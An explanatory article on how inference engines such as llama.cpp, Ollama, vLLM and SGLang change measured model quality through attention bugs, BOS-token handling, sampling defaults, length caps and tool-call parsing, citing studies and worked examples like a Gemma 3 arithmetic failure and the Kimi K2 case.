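# How inference engines such as llama.cpp, vLLM and SGLang affect the measured quality of language models

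## What an inference engine does between the weights and the score

A trained language model is a large file of numbers called weights. An inference engine is the program that loads this file onto a processor, turns a question into input, carries out the calculation and returns text. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) counted 200 engines in a January 2026 survey, including llama.cpp, vLLM and SGLang. Published test scores usually carry only the model's name, but they also depend on the engine, and a bad engine can lower the score of a good model.

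A bug in an inference engine can make a model fail at simple arithmetic. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of engine errors, quotes two answers from Google's Gemma 3 to the same word problem, which asks for the total cost of two subs at $7.50 each, two bags of chips at $1.50 each and two cookies at $1.00 each, plus a 20% delivery fee and a $5.00 tip. In Transformers, a widely used code library, the model added 15, 3 and 2 to get 20, calculated the fee as 4 and gave the correct total of $29. In vLLM, the model used the same weights and priced the subs, chips and cookies correctly, but then added them as 15 + 15 + 15 = 45 and gave a total of $100, which doesn't follow even from the wrong subtotal. vLLM had set up the model's attention layers incorrectly and raised no error. Someone who saw only the second answer would reasonably conclude that Gemma 3 cannot do primary-school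 arithmetic.

### One request from start to finish

According to *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025), the engine reads its configuration, loads the weights and opens a network port before any request arrives. A loading error can assign a block of weights to the wrong part of the model.

The request is a list of messages, each with a role such as "system" or "user", along with any tools the model may call and settings such as a length limit. llama.cpp and vLLM both accept requests in the format of OpenAI's API, so switching between them is essentially a URL change, according to Red Hat's comparison of the two. However, if the client leaves out a setting, each engine uses its own default.

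A language model takes a single string as input and continues it. The chat template, a short script that comes with the model, converts the list of messages into that string. It marks where each turn starts and ends and formats the tool definitions as they were formatted in training. If the template is wrong or outdated, the model still answers, but the prompt is in a format it wasn't trained on, and the answers are often worse.

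Next the tokeniser cuts the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with an integer, its token ID. A few special tokens mark structure instead of text. The most common is the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. Pape and colleagues found that Ollama and LMDeploy wrongly inserted a BOS token into prompts that were already complete, and Gu and colleagues traced a drop in Gemma 3's accuracy to vLLM leaving one out.

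Now comes the forward pass, the calculation proper. Each token ID becomes a vector, and the model's layers update the vectors one after another. The part of a layer that lets tokens influence each other is attention. From every token the layer computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. For the current token, it compares q with the key of each token up to and including that one and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

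weight of token j = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here d is the length of the key vectors. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. In some layers of some models, the sum covers only a window of recent tokens, which reduces computation. Each operation runs on a graphics processor (GPU) or another accelerator as a kernel, a small program for one task such as attention or matrix multiplication. If the engine's version of a layer differs from the original, or a kernel has a bug, the engine usually keeps running and produces an array of the right shape with the wrong numbers in it.

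The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the answer grows, so the engine stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. According to Red Hat's figures, the cache for one long conversation can fill dozens of gigabytes of GPU memory. Engines therefore split the cache into blocks, move the blocks around and share them between requests that begin with the same text. An error in tracking these blocks can attach the wrong keys and values to a request.

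The last layer produces one logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). When two logits are almost equal, a tiny rounding difference can swap their order.

The engine then samples one token. A low temperature concentrates the choice on the top candidates, and at temperature 0 the engine always takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. Evaluators like greedy decoding because it removes deliberate randomness, although it can make some reasoning models repeat themselves. The engine may also apply extra rules that change the logits before sampling. An unsuitable rule, such as a penalty on tokens the model has already used, can cause errors in a long calculation.

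The engine appends the chosen token to the sequence and runs the forward pass again, until the model produces an end token or the answer reaches the length limit. Small causes can have large effects because each new token depends on the earlier ones. After the faulty vLLM run wrote 45 as the cost of the food, it calculated the 20% fee from 45 and did not recheck that figure later.

The engine converts the token IDs back into text and usually drops the special tokens. If it drops a marker that the next stage depends on, that stage fails even though the model generated the marker.

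The next stage is the parser, which splits the model's raw output into separate fields. A recent model's output can contain reasoning, a tool call (a request to run an outside function, written in a model-specific syntax) and the reply to the user, all in one string. If the parser fails to recognise a valid tool call, it returns the call as ordinary text and the tool never runs. Gu and colleagues list broken tool calls and malformed JSON (the data format most APIs use) among the symptoms that developers report.

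The engine returns the fields in an API response, along with the reason generation stopped. That reason may be the only field that distinguishes a reply cut off at the length limit from a finished one, so a client that ignores it will treat the truncated reply as the model's complete answer.

Last, the benchmark's scorer extracts the answer from the reply. For the sandwich problem, it might compare the final number in the reply with 29, in which case it would mark a reply that ends "$29, including the $5 tip" as wrong.

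### The benchmark harness is a separate program

The scorer is part of the harness, the program that runs a benchmark, and not part of the engine. The harness writes the question into a prompt, sends it to the engine, extracts an answer from the output and compares it with the answer key. A poor extraction rule lowers the score in every engine or, more confusingly, only in engines whose output has a slightly different layout.

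Either the client or the engine can apply the chat template. In one example from vLLM (2025), the client applies it and passes the engine a finished string; with vLLM's chat interface, the engine applies it. Two teams can thus both report a score "on vLLM" after giving the model different text. In their experiments, Pape and colleagues applied the template outside the engines so that every engine would start from the same string, but Ollama still added its BOS token, even with the option for raw prompts switched on. Evaluators therefore have to inspect the engine, as well as the prompt the harness sends, to know what the model received.

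Four benchmarks recur in the evidence on engines. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 school-level arithmetic word problems like the sandwich question. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so each is worth about half a percentage point. LiveCodeBench gives the model programming problems and runs the model's code against tests. In tau-bench, the model plays a customer-service agent who talks with a simulated customer, must follow a company's rules and calls tools, so the score depends on the parser as well as on the text.

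### llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM, SGLang and Transformers

Of the 200 engines in the survey, 121 are software that people run on their own machines. The other 79 are hosted platforms and routing services, where the user has much less control over what happens to a request.

llama.cpp began as a way to run Meta's Llama models on a laptop. Its author, Georgi Gerganov, released it in March 2023 with a note, quoted by Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, that he had written it in an evening and had "no idea if it works correctly". It has since become the main engine for consumer hardware. It is written in plain C and C++ and runs on ordinary processors, with a GPU as an option. Its models come as GGUF files, which bundle the weights with the tokeniser's configuration and a description of the architecture. They are often quantised, meaning that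 each weight takes fewer bits: Red Hat gives the example of a Gemma 4 model that shrinks from about 60 GB at 16 bits to about 18 GB at 4 bits. Bundling makes models easy to swap. It also means that a setting someone got wrong during conversion travels with every copy of the file.

Ollama is a wrapper that makes llama.cpp easier to install and use, but it has also used other code to run models. According to Sleeping Robots' *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Ollama*, a hostile blog post, Ollama switched in mid-2025 to its own code, built on ggml, the library of numerical routines that llama.cpp uses, and reintroduced bugs that llama.cpp had fixed years before. In June 2026, Ollama (2026) announced version 0.30, which supports GGUF models through llama.cpp, alongside a different engine for Apple's chips. A score labelled "Ollama" may therefore come from any of three codebases, depending on the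 version and the machine.

vLLM and SGLang are built for data centres, where many people use one model at once. Their main technique is batching, the processing of several requests in the same forward pass. vLLM batches continuously: as soon as one answer ends, another request takes its place, without waiting for the rest of the group. In Red Hat's test of Llama 3.1 8B on a single data-centre GPU, llama.cpp and vLLM were about equally fast with one user, and with 64 simultaneous users vLLM produced roughly 44 times as many tokens per second. SGLang does much the same job, with particular attention to reusing the KV cache between requests that share an opening. For an evaluator batching has a cost. The other requests in a batch can change the order in which a kernel adds numbers up, and with it the rounding, so Pape and colleagues ran their main comparison one request at a time.

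The usual reference is Transformers, Hugging Face's library, which covers more than 450 model architectures in readable code. In *Transformers v5* (2025), Hugging Face says it aims to make the library the "source of truth" for how each model works. Gerganov calls it the go-to place for reference implementations, and both Pape and colleagues and Gu and colleagues measure other engines against it. This convention is sensible, but Transformers can have bugs too, and Gu and colleagues claim only that a correct reference often exists.

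### Why engines rewrite each model's code

Even when Transformers has a readable and trusted version of a model, llama.cpp can't run it, because Transformers is written in Python on top of the PyTorch library and llama.cpp uses neither. According to llama.cpp's instructions, developers add a new architecture by converting the weights to GGUF, defining the architecture and then rebuilding the whole calculation from ggml operations.

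vLLM does use PyTorch, and its developers still rewrite, for speed. The procedure in vLLM's *Basic Model* starts from a copy of the original code. The programmer removes everything that only training needs, changes the inputs so that the tokens of many requests lie end to end in one flat array, and puts in vLLM's own attention layer. To spread a large model over several GPUs, the programmer also replaces the matrix multiplications with versions that split the work, and then writes code that loads each published weight into its new position.

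Any of these steps can go wrong without causing a crash. Transformers computes queries, keys and values in three separate modules, but vLLM typically fuses them into one, so the loading code has to put three matrices in the right places. Components with the same name can also do different things. RotaryEmbedding deals with token positions in both libraries, but the Transformers version only calculates the sines and cosines of the rotation angles, while the vLLM version applies the rotation to the queries and keys. The guide also has a special entry for models that mix windowed and full attention, with an instruction to read the right window for every layer, which is the detail that was wrong for Gemma 3.

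Hand-written copies of model code are becoming less necessary. Since 2025 vLLM has been able to load a model's Transformers code directly, and both vLLM and SGLang now fall back on that code for models they do not support natively. *Native-speed vLLM transformers modeling backend* (Mellor and Lysandre, 2026) addressed the remaining objection, which was speed. It tested three Qwen3 models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, and the Transformers code matched or beat the hand-written version's throughput on each. Loading the code directly avoids mistakes made in copying it by hand, but vLLM is still not equivalent to Transformers, because it supplies its own attention kernels, cache and sampling, and now also rewrites parts of the model's code automatically while loading it. As of July 2026, this method did not yet work for models with linear attention, a variant of attention that needs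 less computation.

### Four sources of difference, and the limits of the model

When the same weights do worse in one engine than in another, the reason falls under one or more of four headings.

A runtime fault is an error in the engine or serving system that makes it compute or return something its developers did not intend. The Gemma 3 answer of $100 is an example. It is also a silent error, because the response was well formed and came with no warning.

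In a setting mismatch, the software works as designed, but the input format, a sampling setting or a limit does not suit the model. A typical example is Ollama's default repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared, even though step-by-step arithmetic has to repeat numbers. The distinction between a setting mismatch and a runtime fault is not always clear. Pape and colleagues count Ollama's extra BOS token as an engine default, but a user who asked for the prompt to be passed through unchanged could fairly call it a bug.

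Numerical drift is the small difference in results that rounding causes between correct implementations. For instance, llama.cpp adds up the products in a matrix multiplication at 32-bit precision, so its results differ slightly from those of an engine that works in 16 bits throughout. Drift often looks like a bug to developers. In the resolved vLLM and SGLang issues that Gu and colleagues classified, about 19% of the causes were numerical precision, with no flaw in the code's logic.

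A deliberate approximation gives up some exactness to gain speed or save memory, such as storing 16-bit weights in 4 bits. People who download a 4-bit GGUF file know they are choosing an approximation, but a hosting company's customers may not know that their model uses one.

A model limitation, by contrast, remains when the engine is correct and the settings are right. Llama 3.1 8B scored between 22% and 26% on GPQA Diamond in Transformers and in all five engines that Pape and colleagues tested. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%, so the most likely explanation is that the model cannot answer such questions.

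Several causes can also affect the same score. Ollama ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek with both the extra BOS token and the repetition penalty, and correcting either one raised the model's GSM8K score.

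## Special tokens, sampling defaults and length limits

An engine can do its arithmetic correctly and still lower a model's score, because it also controls which special tokens the model receives, how each new token is picked and when the answer has to stop. Such settings caused the largest gaps that Pape and colleagues found between engines, larger than any effect of rounding. Incorrect settings are easy to fix once someone notices them.

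### The beginning-of-sequence token

Some developers put a BOS token in front of every text they train a model on, and others use none. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 were trained with one. Qwen3 was not, so it doesn't need one. A model trained with a BOS token can depend on it heavily, probably because attention weights always sum to 1, so a layer must assign them somewhere even when nothing in the earlier text is relevant. Many models learn to put this weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. A BOS token suits this role because it is always in the same place and has no meaning of its own. If the engine leaves it out, an ordinary word takes its place, and the model receives a kind of input that was rare or absent in its training.

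Engines often get this wrong because two pieces of software can add the token. The chat template may write it at the start of the string, and the tokeniser may add it again when converting the string to IDs. A vLLM contributor, nike00811 (2025), in *[Bugfix] llm.chat bos token duplicate*, described this sequence for Llama 3.1 8B and proposed a patch, which the project did not merge. llama.cpp has code to remove a duplicate, but until about August 2025 it could leave both tokens in. According to *common : fix double bos, use common_chat_templates for add_bos and add_eos*, this could happen when the input parameters and the template disagreed, because the code read the relevant setting from the parameters instead of the template.

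Pape and colleagues measured how GSM8K accuracy was affected by the extra BOS token that Ollama added even to finished prompts. Removing it raised accuracy by 8.34 points for Llama 3.1 8B (110 of the 1,319 questions) and by 7.35 points for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model. LMDeploy added a BOS token only for the DeepSeek model, and removing it raised accuracy by 4.70 points. These losses are surprisingly large. The attention sink is a good explanation for the damage from a missing BOS token, but a duplicate leaves the first one in its usual place, so it is less clear why it does so much harm.

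The fault affected some benchmarks more than others. In LMDeploy, the DeepSeek model scored 35.86% on GPQA Diamond with or without the extra token. In Ollama, Llama 3.1 8B gained 4.55 points on GPQA Diamond when the token was removed, but that is only nine questions, and the model was scoring about as well as random guessing.

A missing token can also lower the score, as it did for Gemma 3 on GSM8K in vLLM. vLLM's developers confirmed the cause, but Gu and colleagues don't report the size of the drop. This problem was separate from the faulty attention layers that produced the $100 answer in the same model and engine.

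A GGUF file stores a setting for whether to add a BOS token. In April 2026, *convert : set "add bos" == True for Gemma 4* (ggerganov, 2026) corrected llama.cpp's conversion script for Gemma 4 and added code to handle existing GGUF files.

An evaluator can detect a missing or duplicate BOS token by printing the token IDs that the engine feeds to the model. For Llama 3.1, the list should start with exactly one 128000, the ID of its BOS token. This check won't catch other template mistakes, such as those that broke tool calls in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.

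### Repetition penalties

The purpose of a repetition penalty is to stop the model from going round in circles. If z is the logit of a token that has appeared recently and p is the penalty, the engine replaces z with:

z / p, if z is positive

z × p, if z is negative

The rule needs two cases because dividing a negative number by p would raise it.

Suppose the correct next token has a logit of 20.0 and has already appeared, while a wrong token has a logit of 19.0 and has not. Without a repetition penalty, the correct token is about 2.7 times as likely as the wrong one. A penalty of 1.1 reduces its logit to 20.0 / 1.1 ≈ 18.2, which makes the wrong token about 2.3 times as likely as the correct one. At this setting, a used token with a positive logit z stays ahead of an unused one only if it leads by more than z/11. Adding the same number to every logit would not change the model's original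 probabilities, but it would change the effect of the penalty. The same penalty can therefore be mild for one model and harsh for another, depending on how high their logits are.

Sampling defaults can affect the output even under greedy decoding (temperature 0), because a penalty can change which token ranks first. Filters that discard unlikely tokens make no difference, since the top token always passes them.

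The correct solution to the sandwich problem shows how a repetition penalty harms step-by-step arithmetic. The solution calculates $15, $3 and $2, then has to repeat 15, 3 and 2 to add them up, and repeat the total of 20 to work out the fee. Ollama's penalty covers the last 64 tokens by default, which is about the length of that calculation. The correct number is usually probable enough to be chosen despite the penalty, but a long solution repeats many numbers, and one error can make every later step wrong.

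Pape and colleagues changed Ollama's repetition penalty from its default of 1.1 to 1.0, which switches it off. The DeepSeek model's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 11.67 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 1.67. Qwen3 4B's accuracy stayed the same, although some of its individual answers changed. The table shows GSM8K accuracy in percent, with each correction tested separately.

| Model and engine | Default settings | Extra BOS removed | Penalty off | Transformers |
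|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 74.30 | 82.64 | 75.97 | 84.23 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, Ollama | 61.87 | 69.22 | 73.54 | 78.47 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, LMDeploy | 73.54 | 78.24 | – | 78.47 |
| Qwen3 4B, Ollama | 90.75 | – | 90.75 | 90.83 |

The gains from the two corrections do not simply add up. For the DeepSeek model in Ollama, their sum is 19.02 points, which would raise its score to 80.89%, higher than in Transformers. Presumably, each correction alone fixes the answers to some of the same questions.

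The penalty may also have shortened the model's reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, the DeepSeek model's outputs were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter in Ollama than in Transformers. Pape and colleagues note that this model can repeat itself under greedy decoding, and a penalty tends to reduce such repetition.

Some models need a presence penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has already appeared. In March 2026, Ollama 0.17.5 fixed a fault that made Qwen 3.5 models repeat themselves "due to no presence penalty", according to PenguinPulse's *Ollama v0.17.5 Adds Qwen 3.5 Models* (2026). Users might have to download the models again to get the fix, which suggests that the setting was part of the model package. If so, an updated engine with an old download could still show the fault.

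A repetition penalty that the user sets can also have no effect. The pkg.go.dev documentation for Ollama's own engine at version 0.11.2 describes a sampler that accepts a temperature and several filters but no repetition penalty, so models that ran on that engine probably had no penalty applied.

### Temperature and other defaults

An engine can take a sampling setting from the request, from the settings packaged with the model or from its own defaults. Problems arise when the client leaves a setting out and the evaluator doesn't know which value the engine used.

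Ollama's chat interface used to apply the settings packaged with the model, while its OpenAI-compatible interface, which many benchmark programs use, set temperature or top-p to 1.0 if the request omitted it. Version 0.40.14, released on 3 November 2026, removed this difference, according to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026). Rerunning a benchmark after that update could therefore give a different score from the same weights and the same request.

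Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* lists a default temperature of 0.8, top-k of 40 and top-p of 0.9, which apply when neither the request nor the model package sets a value. The engine then considers only the 40 most likely tokens, and among these only the smallest group whose probabilities add up to 90%. These defaults are reasonable for conversation, but they add randomness to a test that the evaluator may have meant to run greedily.

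Many models on Hugging Face come with a generation_config.json file, which holds the developer's recommended settings. vLLM and SGLang began using this file by default in 2025. If a request doesn't specify a temperature, they use the developer's value if the file has one, while other engines may use a different value. *Sampling args in llama-server* explains that a request to llama.cpp's server can override the temperature the operator chose at start-up. With any engine, it is safest to send every setting explicitly.

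The next table compares some defaults of llama.cpp and Ollama. The 2025 values come from the blog post *LLM Sampling Methods Comparison*. Min-p discards tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, so a value of 0.1 removes every token less than a tenth as likely as the top one.

| Setting | llama.cpp, April 2025 | Ollama, April 2025 | Ollama, current documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
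| Repetition penalty | 1.0 (off) | 1.1 | 1.0 (off) |
| Min-p | 0.1 | 0.0 (off) | 0.0 (off) |
| Random seed | random | 0 | 0 |
| Limit on new tokens | none | none | none |

In 2025, Ollama penalised repetition by default and llama.cpp did not, although Ollama ran many of its models through llama.cpp's code. Pape and colleagues tested Ollama 0.13.5, and their results show how much a bad default can lower scores. Ollama has since dropped the penalty and had reached version 0.40.17 by late November 2026, so a current installation with default settings should no longer lose points to the penalty.

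### Limits on the length of an answer

Most benchmark programs cap the number of new tokens the engine may generate for each answer. If the cap is too low, generation stops before the working is finished, and the scorer finds no answer or the wrong number.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the effect by running Qwen3-8B on the whole GSM8K test set with seven different length caps. Every run used vLLM 0.11.0, greedy decoding, and the same prompts and scoring rule.

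| Cap (new tokens) | Accuracy (%) | Answers cut off (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 100.0 |
| 16 | 1.36 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.27 | 100.0 |
| 128 | 4.85 | 99.1 |
| 256 | 51.55 | 59.2 |
| 512 | 92.04 | 3.0 |
| 1,024 | 93.18 | 0.2 |

The model answered only one of 1,319 questions correctly with a cap of 8 tokens, and more than 90% with a cap of 1,024. Accuracy rose steeply between 128 and 512 tokens because most solutions end in that range. Doubling the cap from 512 to 1,024 added only 1.14 points.

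The row for 256 tokens is the most misleading, because 51.55% is a believable score for a mediocre model. Only the truncation rate, the share of answers that hit the cap, shows that something is wrong. Even this rate doesn't show exactly how much the cap lowered the score, because a truncated answer can still be correct. At 256 tokens, 40.8% of answers were complete but 51.55% were correct, so the engine cut off correct answers to at least a tenth of the questions. In those cases the model had probably already written the result and was still adding to it.

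Default length limits can be far below what such a task needs. In 2025, vLLM's Python interface stopped after 16 new tokens and SGLang's native interface after 128, unless the caller or the model's settings specified another limit. In Verma's test, those limits led to scores of 1.36% and 4.85%. Ollama and llama.cpp set no limit by default, so a model that gets stuck in a loop can keep generating text for a very long time.

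Short length limits affect reasoning models most because these models write out their reasoning before the answer. Verma also ran Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode on and a cap of 256 tokens. The reasoning used all 256 tokens every time, so the model never began its answer, and accuracy was 8.4%. Without reasoning, the same model scored 51.55% under the same cap. A reader who saw only these two scores would conclude that reasoning makes the model worse at arithmetic.

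An evaluation that gives every model the same cap on output tokens puts reasoning models at a disadvantage. Pape and colleagues allowed ordinary models 2,048 new tokens and reasoning models 32,768. Evaluators who reach a model through a hosting provider may not be able to set the cap that high, since some providers impose lower limits. Verma recommends raising the cap on a small sample of questions until almost no answers hit it and the score stops rising, and repeating this for each combination of model and task.

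### Context windows

The context window is the number of tokens the model can work with at once. The prompt and the answer share it, so raising the output cap doesn't help if the window is too small. Pape and colleagues gave reasoning models a window of 34,816 tokens, which leaves 2,048 for the prompt if the answer uses its full 32,768.

Ollama's documentation gives three different defaults for the context window. The *Modelfile Reference* says 2,048 tokens and Ollama's FAQ says 4,096. The first figure is probably out of date, since Ollama raised the default to 4,096 in version 0.6.7, according to a developer, tidely, in a patch for another program (*ollama*). Ollama's *Context length* says that the default depends on the graphics card's memory: about 4,000 tokens below 24 GiB, 32,000 from 24 to 48 GiB and 256,000 above that. If this last page is right, two people can run the same file in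 the same version of Ollama and get different windows. A reasoning model that needs 10,000 tokens for a hard problem would run out of room on a card with less than 24 GiB but not on a larger one. The same page recommends at least 64,000 tokens for coding and agents, sixteen times the default on a small card.

An engine that receives too long a prompt can reject it or truncate it. Truncation is worse for an evaluator because the model still answers. If the missing part contained the instructions or tool definitions, the model will seem to have ignored them. According to Releasebot, one of Ollama's OpenAI-compatible interfaces, /v1/responses, truncated long inputs without warning by default until version 0.40.16, released on 9 November 2026.

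In llama.cpp's server, the operator sets the context window at start-up, and requests cannot change it. In Ollama, requests to the native API can set the window with the `num_ctx` option, and the command `ollama ps` shows each loaded model's window in tokens. Before a benchmark run, that number should be at least the length of the longest prompt plus the output cap.

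## Tool calls and the parsers that read them

Tool-use benchmarks depend on the engine more than plain question benchmarks do, because the engine converts the tool definitions into text and the model's calls back into structured data. An error in either conversion can make a model that uses tools well look unable to use them.

### How a tool call travels

The client sends its messages with an array called `tools`. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description and a schema listing its arguments and their types. The chat template turns this array into text, and the model receives that text rather than the array itself (Tang and Zheng, 2026, *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*).

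Each model family writes tool calls in its own format. The table shows the parts of a raw Kimi K2 call posted by a Hugging Face user, CaryH. Its markers are special tokens.

| Raw output, in order | What the parser does |
|---|---|
| A marker that opens the tool-call section | Starts looking for calls |
| A marker that opens one call | Starts a new entry |
| `functions.get_weather:2` | Stores the string as the call's ID and takes `get_weather` as the tool's name |
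| A marker that opens the arguments | Ends the ID |
| `{"location": "Beijing"}` | Stores the arguments |
| Markers that close the call and the section | Completes the entry |

The client should then receive the following, slightly simplified:

```
{
  "content": null,
  "tool_calls": [{
    "id": "functions.get_weather:2",
    "type": "function",
    "function": {
      "name": "get_weather",
      "arguments": "{\"location\": \"Beijing\"}"
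    }
  }],
  "finish_reason": "tool_calls"
}
```

A finish reason of `tool_calls` means the client should run the function, while `stop` would mean the model had finished its reply. The client runs `get_weather`, adds the call and its result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back. The template then has to write the old call into the new prompt, which can also introduce a formatting error.

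SGLang's *Tool Parser* lists separate parsers for Llama 3, Llama 4, Mistral, Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. Reasoning models need a second parser to separate the reasoning from the reply, and the two parsers can interact. According to SGLang's documentation, a tool call inside the reasoning of Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash ends the reasoning block, so the operator should use the model's reasoning parser and tool-call parser together.

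### How parsers lose calls and answers

When a tool call fails, the response usually doesn't show whether the model or the parser caused it, according to NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting Tool Calls*. The weather call above is an example. CaryH had started vLLM 0.10.0 with its Kimi K2 parser on, but the call came back as ordinary text, markers included, and the tool never ran. A benchmark would record that the model replied without using the tool. In *So you want to use OpenRouter?*, Moustafa (2026) reports the same failure in an assistant that runs on hosted models. It happened so often that he recommends searching the reply text for stray calls.

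A parser can also discard good output. A 2026 bug report to llama.cpp described a fault that appeared after developers rewrote the parsing code. If the new parser stopped before the end of the model's output, the server returned HTTP 500 (an internal error), even when the parser had already extracted a usable answer. One test offered Llama 3.2 a weather tool and asked for a "hello world" program in C. The model wrote the program without calling the tool, but the server returned an error instead of the program.

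Parsing errors can be frequent enough to dominate a result. Woo, Conde and Reviriego compared their own engine with llama.cpp, vLLM and SGLang in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026). In a pilot with a later version of llama.cpp, 34 of 85 requests to Llama 3.1 8B ended in HTTP 500 because the engine could not parse the model's tool calls. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tool use, Llama 3.3 70B passed 24% of the ordinary tasks in llama.cpp and 82% in their engine, with the same 4-bit quantisation. They gave a score of zero to any run that an engine ended with an error. This scoring is a fair measure of what a user would experience, but readers can learn little about the model from it.

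An answer can also end up in the wrong field. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash doesn't reason unless a request asks it to, but SGLang treated its output as reasoning whenever the request omitted the setting, so the whole answer went into `reasoning_content` and `content` was left empty. A scorer that reads only `content` would mark every such answer wrong. *fix(MiMo-V2-Flash): add mimo reasoning parser* (alphabetc1, 2026) corrected this and was merged into SGLang on 1 April 2026. Moustafa describes a similar response from a hosted model, in which all 345 generated tokens were in the reasoning field even though the status code signalled success and the finish reason was `stop`.

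When an engine streams its answer, the parser receives the text in chunks, and faults can depend on how the text is split. Alex-ai-future (2026) found that vLLM lost reasoning when one chunk contained both the end of the reasoning and the start of a tool call, because the second part overwrote the first. Such chunks are common with speculative decoding, which lets the engine produce several tokens in one step. Turning it on can therefore change what the client receives, even though it is meant only to increase speed.

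### Requests that never reach the model

Tang and Zheng measured how often small local models produce a valid tool call and found that much of the result depended on the engine. They ran nine models in Ollama 0.30.8 on a coding task that requires several calls. Before running a model, Ollama checks whether its template is marked as supporting tools. Phi-3 and Gemma 3 failed this check, so Ollama rejected their requests with HTTP 400 (bad request).

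The benchmark program retried, gave up and saved a generic error message as the model's output. A script that counted valid calls would have reported 0% for models that had generated no tokens. llama.cpp accepted the same requests with the same GGUF files. The next table shows how four engines with default settings handled a request with tools.

| Engine | Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-3 mini | Gemma 3 270M |
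|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Call returned as text | Structured call | Rejected | Rejected |
| llama.cpp | Call returned as text | Structured call | Text reply | Text reply |
| vLLM | Rejected | – | Rejected | – |
| SGLang | Call returned as text | – | Text reply | – |

vLLM rejects every such request until the operator switches on automatic tool choice and names a parser. Tang and Zheng did both, choosing a parser called Hermes, and vLLM still returned no structured calls. Qwen2.5-Coder had written its call inside a code block, where the parser did not look for it. Phi-3 had answered in prose, which no parser could have turned into a call.

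They also tested clearer instructions. Keeping the `tools` array and adding a plain-text list of the tools, with the required call format, raised the rate of valid calls from 23% to 82% for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, from 59% to 89% for the 7B version, and from 60% to 82% for Llama 3.2. But when they removed the array and kept only the text, Llama 3.2's rate fell to 44%, because this setup bypassed the call format it had learned. Using the same interface for every model therefore favours some of them.

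The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size, since each rate comes from eight episodes. With text instructions alone, Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B scored 34% if each episode counts equally and 85% if each turn does. The difference comes mostly from one episode in which the model repeated valid calls for 41 turns. Tang and Zheng recommend averaging by episode and recording a rejected request as a separate outcome.

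An engine can also reject a request partway through a task. In Woo and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM and SGLang rejected conversation histories in which one turn contained several tool calls, even though they had accepted those calls when the model generated them.

### The template and the parser have to match

Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, show that a template and parser that don't match a model can completely hide its ability to call functions. They ran Qwen2.5-Coder 7B in vLLM on parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which checks whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. The model scored 0.00 on simple Python functions with the template and Hermes parser documented for the wider Qwen2.5 family, and 0.96 with a template and parser made for Qwen2.5-Coder.

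To find out which component was responsible, they tried all four combinations on 200 requests and counted the calls that the parser found.

| | Family template | Coder template |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes parser | 0 | 0 |
| Coder parser | 0 | 196 |

An engineer who replaced only the template, or only the parser, would have seen no improvement and might have ruled out the component at fault. The Hermes parser looks for calls inside a specific pair of tags, which the model had left out. Wang and Sang then ran a separate program over 100 of the original responses from the failing setup. It found 97 well-formed calls, 92 of which passed BFCL's official check. This is strong evidence because the correct calls were already in the model's output.

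Wang and Sang replayed 4,254 responses and found none that vLLM's configured parser should have accepted under its own rules but did not. The problem is therefore a setting mismatch, not a runtime fault, under the four headings used for differences between engines.

A mismatched parser can also hide differences in tool use between models of different sizes. Wang and Sang tested five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 100 programming problems, giving the models a tool for running tests. With the mismatched parser, vLLM reported no calls from any of them. The raw text contained apparent calls in 0, 4, 21, 36 and 80 responses, from the smallest model (1.5B) to the largest (32B).

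Recovering tool calls hidden by a template or parser mismatch does not always raise the final score. On 115 retail tasks from tau-bench, the matching template and parser increased the number of detected calls from 0 to 636, but the number of tasks the 7B model solved rose only from 7 to 10, a difference that could be chance. Most of the tasks were too hard for the model either way.

### The Kimi K2 case

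Kimi K2 had three compatibility problems in vLLM 0.11.0. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer found them with Moonshot's K2-Vendor-Verifier, a test for companies that host the model. The test sends about 4,000 requests and counts, among other things, the tool calls that fit their schemas. Moonshot's own API produced 1,286 successful calls and its Turbo version 1,301, and neither made schema errors. vLLM produced 218 successful calls and 30 that broke the schema.

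Most of the missing calls occurred because the prompt ended without the marker that opens the assistant's turn and signals the model to start its reply. Kimi's template adds this marker when the `add_generation_prompt` option is set. Kimi's tokeniser accepted the option only through a catch-all for extra options, but vLLM, for security reasons, passed on only the options that a tokeniser declares by name. vLLM therefore dropped the option without an error, and the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering.

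The engineer found the problem by applying the template outside vLLM and sending the finished string to vLLM's plain completion interface. Most of the failures disappeared. The weights and the calculation were the same in both cases, so the fault had to be in how vLLM prepared the prompt.

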